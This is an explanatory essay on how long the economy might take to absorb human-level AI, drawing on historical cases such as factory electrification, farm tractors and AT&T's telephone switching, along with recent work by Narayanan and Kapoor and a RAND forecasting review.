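# How quickly the economy would follow human-level AI

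## What does it mean for the economy to lag behind human-level AI?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A capability is anything an AI system can do when given the task, even if nobody uses it for that. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability existing and its effect on the economy. Estimates of this lag for human-level AI range from months to decades. The longer the lag, the more time workers, firms and governments have to adjust once the technology exists.

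Suppose that a laboratory today finishes an AI that can do an accountant's whole job, including keeping the ledgers, chasing missing invoices, preparing the tax return and explaining the result to the client. Output has not changed yet. Someone must build a product around the model, with access to bank records, a link to the tax authority and an audit trail. A firm must decide to buy it. Regulators and insurers must permit it, or at least settle who is liable for a wrong return. The firm must also reorganise, because a practice that bills by the hour and trains its juniors on routine bookkeeping cannot add the software and otherwise work as before. The developer needs enough computing power to serve every client at once, much more than a demonstration takes. Even then, national output rises only if clients get more or better accounting, or if the accountants go on to produce something else.

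### From invention to diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts these steps into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider process through which adoption spreads, and for a disruptive technology it includes changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws. In the accountant's case, the model is the invention, the bookkeeping product is the innovation, the purchase is the adoption, and everything after the purchase is part of diffusion.

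Narayanan redrew the scheme in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), with software engineering as the example. Models improve quickly, and coding agents turn them into something programmers can use. Early adopters began with "vibe coding", in which a person lets the AI write a program and hardly checks it, and then moved to more careful methods. Adaptation, the restructuring of the industry itself, comes last. Narayanan thinks this takes decades and had not really started even in software. One guess in the keynote is that companies will stop buying programs built for millions of users and have their own written in-house, which would make it unclear what software companies are for.

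The stages also feed back into each other. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, explains that each later stage depends on the earlier ones, while the earlier ones advance through lessons that can be learned only from use. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an accounting AI may find out how an office handles its awkward clients only by working there. How much this slows the process depends on what the AI is assumed to be able to do. An AI that can do the whole job as well as a person can presumably pick up an office's habits as a new employee does, but one that can only pass the accountancy exams may not.

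The scheme comes from the study of general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity, computers and the internet are the usual examples. People use electricity through lamps, motors and refrigerators, and somebody had to invent each of them. A general-purpose technology therefore reaches different industries at different times, and there is no single date on which the economy adopts it. Human-level AI would fit the description, but unlike electricity, it could invent some of its own applications.

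### Where to stop the clock

People who disagree about how long the economy would lag behind human-level AI often have different end points in mind. One is first use, when somebody has tried the technology. Another is intensive use, when the technology accounts for a large share of working hours. A third is a rise in measured productivity, which is output per hour worked. A fourth is faster GDP growth, when the economy's total output rises at a higher rate year after year.

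Many people can use AI while it still has little effect on productivity. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it figured in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding estimate of the gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That range is a quarter of the range for hours, which implies an assumption that an hour of work with AI yields about 25% more than an hour without it. The productivity gain was therefore inferred from hours of use rather than measured in the national accounts.

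The gap between higher productivity and faster growth is just as large. A gain of 0.875 points raises the level of productivity. Spread over two years, it would add less than half a point to growth each year, and then nothing more unless people kept making deeper use of AI. Sustaining faster growth requires a new gain every year. In a companion essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted.

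The effects that could mark the end of the lag may not move together. If AI replaces accountants and they find no other work, output per hour worked rises while GDP stays roughly the same. A claim that "the economy" will respond in two years, or in thirty, means little unless we know which effect it refers to.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls this lag the "diffusion gap". It runs from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them, and includes the time needed to release the system, get past regulators and train it for particular uses. This measures the time until AI is used intensively, and GDP could respond earlier or later than that.

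### Where to start it

The starting point of the lag is harder to define because it depends on what counts as human-level AI, and some definitions almost determine the lag's length on their own.

If we define human-level AI by test scores, the economy's measured lag also includes the years developers spend making systems able to do the work. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose scoring AI systems on each against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median person on all ten and have no customers, in part because it might still be unable to do a job such as closing a company's books. Burnell and colleagues stress that their tests are no substitute for trying a system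 on the actual work, and they look to those trials, rather than to cognitive scores, to predict economic effects.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), deliberately allows for a lag by proposing to define AGI by potential. A system would qualify once it could substitute for labour, whether or not it had replaced anyone. Morris and colleagues prefer this definition because deployment faces legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to what the system can do.

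OpenAI's 2018 charter is harder to classify. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If "outperform" means "would outperform if used", this is a definition by potential too, and the lag can be any length. If it means that the systems are already doing the work, hardly any lag remains by the time they qualify as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor read it the second way. They think the charter describes the state of the world, so looking for that property in a system in a laboratory is a category error. Their example is medical research, which sometimes requires large experiments on people. If society refuses to let AI systems run such experiments, AI cannot do the medical researcher's job, however able it is.

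*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists, among other definitions of AGI, a commercial one from a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI reaches AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. By this definition, AGI more or less implies a very large economic effect.

So a person who expects AGI to transform the economy at once and a person who expects a thirty-year wait may be describing the same sequence of events. To ask how long the economy would take to follow, we need to define AGI by what it could do, because defining it by its actual economic effects builds the answer into the question. The definition should require that AI could do the whole job, including whatever a competent person learns in the first months. Otherwise, missing capability will look like slow diffusion.

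Which tasks count as "economically valuable" may change as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a task to lose value once machines do it cheaply, while people move to tasks that machines do not yet do. AI would then have to master those tasks too before it met a standard based on economically valuable work. Using a fixed list of jobs from a given year solves this measurement problem, but it can't be used to predict what people will be doing afterwards.

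Definitions also differ on whether human-level AI must be able to do physical work. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", required systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Most later definitions require less. A RAND report with the Centre for Future Generations (2025) counts only "economically useful cognitive work". Morris and colleagues also leave out physical tasks, and they doubt that OpenAI's charter is meant to include them, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

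For the same course of events, the lag is longer if human-level AI is defined by cognitive work alone than if the definition includes robots. Software can replace an accountant, but replacing a cook or a roofer also takes a robot. Under the cognitive definition, human-level AI arrives earlier, and the lag before it changes the whole economy includes the time it takes to invent good robots as well as to build them. If the definition includes robots, human-level AI arrives only once they have been invented, so the lag covers just building and installing them.

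### Separating diffusion from capability and takeoff

Forecasters disagree partly because they define terms differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, tries to isolate the remaining disagreement by distinguishing three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

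Three substantive disagreements remain after this sorting. The first is about capability, meaning whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data. The second is about takeoff, which here means how fast AI improves further once it matches people at key cognitive tasks. The third is about diffusion, or how fast existing capabilities change the economy. Any combination of answers is possible. AI could improve rapidly in laboratories while little changes outside them, or modest improvements could spread very fast. The people whom Sarma and colleagues label economic skeptics may accept that AGI is close and still expect the economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

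Those who expect fast diffusion cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. They add that competition would push firms to adopt AI, and that a sufficiently capable system could solve many of its own deployment problems. Those who expect delay reply that sign-ups are the wrong measure. They argue that regulation, liability, reorganisation, political resistance and the time needed to build physical equipment would slow adoption.

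The evidence in the review does not show whether integration is simply slow or whether these are the early years of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms pay for training and redesign, and rises later. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used the model GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Danish labour-market data showed minimal effects up to early 2024. All of this evidence concerns systems well short of human level (the METR trial used tools from early 2025).

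Different evidence would settle each disagreement. On capability, Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems. On takeoff, they would track how much of AI research AI itself does, though they caution that more automation may only be what it takes to keep up the current pace. AI companies hold most of that data.

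The review offers the least hope of settling how quickly AI will diffuse through the economy. Current evidence is mixed, since fast uptake suggests low barriers to adoption but the lack of aggregate effects suggests high ones. An answer may have to wait until firms and regulators are dealing with far more capable systems, or until someone develops a theory of how capable AI must be to overcome their resistance. No existing model uses validated parameters to relate technical capability to economic change. The review recommends better records of how businesses use AI, more rigorous productivity studies and separate models for each sector.

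Records of why firms turn down AI systems could show whether the obstacle is capability or diffusion, which counts of users cannot show. Capability is the obstacle when a firm rejects an accounting system because it gets one tax return in twenty wrong. If the system has passed every trial and the firm still rejects it because no insurer will cover it or the partners will not reorganise, the obstacle is diffusion.

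The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that nearly all of today's delay is of the first kind. A heading in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reads "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". If that is right, the lag for a true human-level AI might be closer to the months a firm needs to hire someone and settle them in. Alexander allows that the gap could close very fast, for instance if the AI soon became superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the lag to last decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

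## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and what held them up?

People who expect a lag of decades usually argue from history, and most often cite the electric motor. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first ran machinery on it in 1883, but American manufacturing didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s. Historians know a good deal about what happened in between, so we can ask which causes of the delay would also slow a technology that does office work.

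### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared electricity with computers at a time when many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. He wrote that 1900 was about as long after Edison's lamp and first power stations as 1990 was after the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1899 electricity lit 3% of American homes and supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

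*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change inside the factories. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or an entire plant.

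Owners at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some new factories adopted "group drive", with several motors that each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Managers could then shut down an idle department, or put a workshop in a wing that belts from the main building could hardly have reached. "Unit drive" gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, and in Devine's figures for American manufacturing, output per hour rose much faster from then on.

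| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

One reason for the wait is that cheaper power gave owners little reason to rebuild. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The larger benefit was higher output, but salesmen had been promising lower coal bills, and buyers discovered the gain in output only after they had installed the motors. At a technical meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports of 20% or 30% more production from the same floor space, machinery and workforce.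 These figures were the owners' estimates, and satisfied owners were probably the most eager to report.

Unit drive also cost more to install. Under group drive, one motor drove many machines and could be sized for their average load, since they rarely all ran at full power at once. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which had to meet that machine's peak load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. The machines had to change too. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to take a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

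The supply of electricity also slowed the spread of electric motors. In 1909 most factory motors ran on power generated at the factory, and many small firms could not afford to generate their own. By 1919 utilities had built large steam turbines and long-distance lines, and they supplied 57% of motor capacity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds a political cause, which is that utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, so they could join local networks into regional ones.

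David and Wright blame the slow pace of factory electrification before the 1920s largely on old factories that still worked. An owner who had already paid for a building and its shafts compared the full cost of a new plant with only the running cost of the old one, so keeping the old plant could be cheaper for years even if the new one was better. Owners therefore waited to electrify until old plants wore out or growing demand justified new ones, and the investment boom of the 1920s brought many new plants at once. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital together) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and it accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

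Electric motors were only part of the reason for the productivity boom. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Higher wages gave firms another reason to reorganise. David and Wright treat the boom as the result of two largely independent developments coinciding, so the forty years between the first factory motor and the boom are a poor measure of how long electrification had to take. With a different labour market or an earlier investment boom, the gains might have come at another time.

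### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electrification is also a single case, and people cite it because it was slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers a broader sample of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It measures each technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its adoption in a given country.

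They infer the date of adoption from the shape of the later record. If we leave out some terms for national income, the logarithm of a technology's use in year *t* is

*y* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · ln(*t* − *v* − *D*)

where *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the country must have started recently, whether its level of use is high or low. Comin and Hobijn estimate *b* and *c* from American data and apply them everywhere, which leaves *a* and *D* to find for each country. For steam and motor ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags run from 25 years to 171.

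The average adoption lag is 45 years in Comin and Hobijn (2010) and 47 years in the 2008 draft of the paper. This often-quoted average describes few actual technologies. In the draft, the median is 35 years and the standard deviation is 39. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

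The method can give absurd results when data are patchy. For 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough observations, it estimated that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and based their results on the 836 estimates they considered plausible and precise.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended the exercise to 31 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) finds an average lag of 41 years, with 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 56 for solar power. Solar power's lag is so much longer than the internet's partly because it is counted from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, long before solar panels were cheap enough to compete. The 2-year lag for 4G mobile networks is understated, because the data count everyone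 a network covers, including people who never use it.

If the lag had kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade from the internet's 6 years, it would have reached zero for technologies invented after about 1997. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues instead fit a percentage decline, in which the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology appears. Their equation gives a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in the mid-2020s, a rough figure that averages over rich and poor countries.

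An adoption lag, even one of eight years, measures only when a technology arrives, not how intensively it is used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates the two separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted at about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. The 45-year figure is the wrong number for the lag between human-level AI and its effect on output in, say, the United States. The United States adopts most technologies early, which would shorten the lag, but the gains come after adoption, which would lengthen it. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but the productivity boom came in the 1920s.

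### Tractors: when waiting made sense

These delays can suggest that people should have adopted new technologies sooner, and the farm tractor looked like a clear example. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and the number didn't fall to about 3 million until 1960. One earlier study of the Corn Belt concluded that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

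Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, disagree. They model a farmer who each year rents the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. This farmer needs no time to learn, can always find a tractor to rent, and feels no attachment to horses. They then feed in the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, along with an estimate of how much tractors improved. The model reproduces the slow start and later acceleration of tractor adoption.

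Improvements in tractors and changes in wages drive the result. As tractors improved, their price for a given quality fell steeply until the mid-1920s. It changed little after that, so cheaper tractors cannot explain why farmers bought so many in the 1940s. Rising wages can explain it, because horses needed more labour than tractors did and stayed competitive for as long as labour was cheap. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

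The fit does not prove that farmers faced no other obstacles, since a model with some friction might match the record too. Manuelli and Seshadri also take the quality of tractors as given and do not explain why manufacturers took so long to improve them. But their result is a reason not to treat every case of slow adoption as evidence of inertia. In a lecture on diffusion, the economist Nancy Stokey (2018) reports that profitability and the cost of adoption also explain very well how fast 12 industrial innovations spread.

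The tractor shows more clearly than electrification how wages could slow the spread of human-level AI. If AI put many people out of work, wages in the affected jobs might fall, and some employers would then find it cheaper to keep people for longer. A high price for running the AI could have the same effect. Even when an AI can do an accountant's whole job, a firm may keep the accountant if the AI costs more per tax return.

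### Telephone switching: when the machine already worked

AT&T took decades to automate telephone switching, although it faced few of the obstacles that slowed farmers' adoption of tractors. An inventor produced an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not open its first dial exchange, in Norfolk, Virginia, until 1919, and did not replace its last operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines AT&T because many of the usual explanations for slow adoption do not apply to it. The company was enormous and well managed, could raise money, made its own equipment, and was testing automatic switches in the 1900s. By the 1920s, operators made up more than half its workforce.

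The thirty-year delay before Norfolk had a different cause from the sixty years that followed. At first, operators were hard to replace because their work affected almost everything else in the company. AT&T had designed its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer relations around a person at a switchboard. To replace that person, it had to redesign the rest, and engineers had to adapt the switch to the company. Feigenbaum and Gross call this kind of task "integral". The opposite is a task that a machine can take over without changing anyone else's work, as when a laundry buys a washing machine.

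Once AT&T knew how to mechanise telephone switching, it moved quite fast where doing so was profitable. It mechanised more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). Most of the remaining manual exchanges were small. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and one with 100,000 has about five billion, so manual switching became unmanageable in cities long before it became a problem in villages. Mechanising a village exchange brought little gain, so AT&T waited until the equipment improved or the town grew. The Depression and the Second World War slowed mechanisation, but Feigenbaum and Gross judge them too brief to account for the lag.

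AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time, which might make it a bad guide to other firms. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation, if anything, rewarded capital spending, because the company could use that spending to justify higher rates. This is a weaker answer to the worry that AT&T could automate slowly because it had few rivals and a newcomer built around automatic exchanges had little chance of taking its customers.

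Feigenbaum and Gross also list technologies that spread fast. Vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in how doctors worked. Hybrid corn needed only different seed, and it went from 10% to 90% of its eventual use in 4 to 12 years, according to estimates that Manuelli and Seshadri cite. Steam locomotives took 54 years to do the same. The speed of adoption seems to depend more on how much else has to change than on how impressive the invention is.

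### How investment can look like failure

Reorganising costs money, and national statistics record it badly. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but when staff spend a year rewriting procedures to make the computer useful, statisticians mostly record only their wages, not the lasting asset they have created. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the effect on measured productivity the "productivity J-curve".

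Suppose an accounting practice has 100 employees and bills $10 million a year, or $100,000 per employee. For two years it takes ten of them off client work to clean up records, redesign procedures around a new system and train the others. Billing drops to $9 million a year with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls by 10%, to $90,000 per employee. But if the work of those ten is worth as much as the lost billing, the practice is still producing $10 million a year, including $1 million for an asset that no statistics count.

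In the third year the ten go back to client work, and with the new system the practice bills $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, from $90,000 to $120,000, but this time the measure overstates the improvement. The practice owns $2 million of hidden capital. If that capital has to earn 25% a year to cover interest and wear, $500,000 of the extra $2 million in billings is the return on it. A statistician who can't see the asset will credit all of the extra billings to better methods.

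Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, replied that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and laws, which typically take decades. In the meantime, productivity may actually fall, not just appear to, because firms spend money on failed experiments and their old assets lose value.

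Electrification only partly fits the J-curve. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then recovered. But about three-fifths of that fall happened before 1899, when electric motors still supplied under 5% of factory power, so preparations for electricity are unlikely to explain most of it. Output per hour worked never fell from one census to the next.

More generally, it is hard to use the J-curve to explain a disappointing technology, because a firm that is building hidden assets and a firm that is wasting its staff's time both show low productivity. We could tell them apart before the upswing only by measuring the hidden investment directly, for example by counting the hours spent on training and redesign.

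### From the cases to a forecast

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It took more than fifty years for engines to become common in factories and about a century for them to move ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, argued from such cases in 2024 that AI's transition would take decades too. A new technology starts out suited to a few uses, engineers improve it until it suits others, and people then have to rebuild whole systems around it. Crawford saw the same pattern beginning in the AI of the time, which helped programmers but was too unreliable for many other jobs. Crawford still thought that economic growth above 10% a year was possible in the long run, and that each past transition had gone faster than the one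 before.

Steam took so long, though, mostly because the engines could not yet do the job. Newcomen's moved back and forth, which suited pumping and little else, and it burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and ploughing had to wait for the petrol tractor. Crawford counts two centuries from the first crude machine. Counting from a machine that could do everything a horse could do, as cheaply, would give a few decades at most. Human-level AI is by definition the equivalent of that later machine. Steam is therefore good evidence that getting from early AI to a transformed economy takes a long time, but weaker evidence that much of that time comes *after* human-level AI. The part of Crawford's argument that applies best to human-level AI is the need to rebuild systems, which delayed AT&T even though its switches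 already worked.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that some countries got more out of the same inventions than others because they spread general-purpose technologies more widely through their economies. This differs from the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power, which Ding credits to its success in spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. To do this, it needed a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers more than it needed a few brilliant laboratories. In the later twentieth century, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, but the United States put computers to work more widely.

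A handful of great powers is a small sample, and they differed in much besides their engineers. But Comin and Hobijn found similar evidence in a much larger sample, estimating that differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. If Ding is right, the diffusion lag depends partly on the country. The same AI could change one economy in ten years and another in thirty, depending on the people available to fit it into ordinary firms.

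### Which of these delays could AI remove?

Steam power spread slowly mostly because early engines worked poorly, and poor early quality was also part of the reason tractors took so long. Human-level AI would by definition already be good enough at the work it can do, though it could still be too expensive. If the definition leaves out physical work, robots may still need to improve from a poor early version, as steam engines did from Newcomen's.

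Slow learning held up electrification for at least a decade or two. One engineer explained in 1891 why factories should distribute power by wire, but in 1926 others were still debating whether to drive machines in groups or give each its own motor. Few people understood both motors and factories. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and supplied the engineering for free, because it could not otherwise be sure that customers would use them well. Human-level AI is more likely to remove this delay than any other, because it could do the engineering needed to put it to use. Once one copy had learned how to reorganise an accounting practice, that knowledge could be shared with every other copy. Some problems would still show up only when the practice ran the new arrangement through a full tax year.

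AI could shorten reorganisation too, but by less. Much of what AT&T had to do was cognitive work, such as redesigning its billing, its accounts and the switch itself. An AI could do this work quickly, and some people say it would fit into a firm as a new employee does, with no redesign. But AI could not so easily get managers to give up their departments or customers to accept a different service. New firms avoid some of this, as new factories did in the 1920s, though they have to win customers from established firms.

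Building equipment is the hardest part to speed up. Power stations and motors took years to build, and working factories stayed in use because their owners had already paid for them. AI can design a replacement, but somebody still has to build it. However, owners might decide differently about AI. A new drive system saved a manufacturer less than 1% of its costs on fuel, and the larger gains were hard to see in advance. Wages are a far bigger and more visible expense in most businesses, so an AI that could do the work for much less would give owners a reason to scrap equipment and ways of working that they would otherwise have kept for another twenty years.

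## Why might the economy take decades to absorb human-level AI?

The case for a lag of decades is compatible with highly capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, is about as optimistic about the technology as the people who build it, but still expects much of the economy to adopt it slowly. All three attribute the delay to factors outside the model, such as the laws that govern its use and the people who would have to hand over decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a speed limit at every stage between a new method and its widespread use, so faster progress in the laboratory would not speed up the later stages.

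### Learning from use when mistakes are costly

AlphaZero needed only a few hours of games against itself to play chess better than any person. Developers of driverless cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software, but the process took more than two decades. Losing a game of chess harms no one, whereas a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only gradually. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and developers cannot easily simulate the work.

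Some errors also stay hidden until people use the system. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input predicted sepsis well in old records, but it came too late to help with live patients.

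Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to worries about safety. Complex models may also add little accuracy on such data, in which case users lose little by keeping the older methods.

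Suppose an accounting AI gets 70% of tax returns right. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of returns, a firm can give it those and have people do the rest. If its failures are unpredictable, someone must check every return. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reports that over about two years of new AI models, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

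Human-level AI would by definition be as dependable as a competent person, but a buyer would still want evidence of that. If an AI ruins a client in a fraction *p* of the tax returns it prepares, the chance of seeing *n* returns without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Being reasonably sure that disasters are rarer than one in 10,000 therefore requires observing about 30,000 returns without one. A practice that files 1,000 a year would need thirty years. A supplier with 300 such practices as customers would need about five weeks, but it can't easily win that many customers before it has the evidence. Early rounds of adoption would therefore be slower than later ones.

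The best reply is that firms hire people on far less evidence. A firm hires an accountant on the basis of a qualification and some references, then learns how well they work during the first few months. An AI that learned as well as a person could start on the same terms, and every copy would benefit from one copy's track record. The feedback argument is therefore much stronger for AI below human level. Once AI reaches human level, the argument applies mainly to rare disasters and to harms that take years to appear, such as a mistake that nobody notices until the tax authority audits the client.

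### Would there be a moment when everything changes?

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that human-level AI would have neither an unmistakable arrival nor an immediate effect. The atomic bomb had both, which made it a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project. Nobody could establish in a laboratory that an AI system can do most jobs, because a test cannot reproduce the mess of real workplaces. Useful products would also arrive at very different times in different occupations.

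Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people let the system do. An AI may correctly identify which payments a company should make, but it cannot make them until someone gives it access to the bank account. On this view, no level of capability brings sudden economic effects by itself.

This is a good argument against a sudden jump but a weaker one for a long wait, because a hundred small steps could all happen within three years. The same essay predicts transformative effects long before AI matches people in every respect, since its abilities are so uneven. If so, many firms will have begun reorganising around weaker systems before human-level AI exists, and the lag after it arrives will be shorter.

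By mid-2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had not shortened their estimate, but they had qualified it. In their original essay, they made no exception even for arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods. Soon afterwards they allowed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might cause some sudden effects, but they still expected wide diffusion to be slow. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future impacts look very different from past ones. This exception is broader, but he thinks it is unlikely to matter soon and denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

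Narayanan and Kapoor have also moved their main example from history to software. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team will answer for. AI has taken over much of the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, where AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases by only 30%. Because software has few regulatory barriers, they expect most other professions to change even more slowly.

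Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, however, and an AI that writes code well may still be bad at deciding and checking. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk asks whether the pattern just reflects the current stage of the technology. He suggests that new companies could be designed around AI from the start, with far less need for a person to take responsibility. The GitHub figures cannot settle this, because they come from systems that still needed people to decide what to do and check the results.

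### Sixteen years to the freeway

Driverless cars are the most useful test of these arguments because they have faced nearly every kind of delay. Google started its project in 2009 and was aiming for freeways from the beginning, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo, which grew out of the project, first offered the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

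Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained the wait by saying that freeway driving is very easy to learn but very hard to master. By the company's account, then, most of the delay came from the limits of its technology, and Waymo would have had good reason to blame regulators if they had held it up. Before the launch, Waymo carried employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year, staged rare events on private tracks, and ran thousands of simulated scenarios, as The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports.

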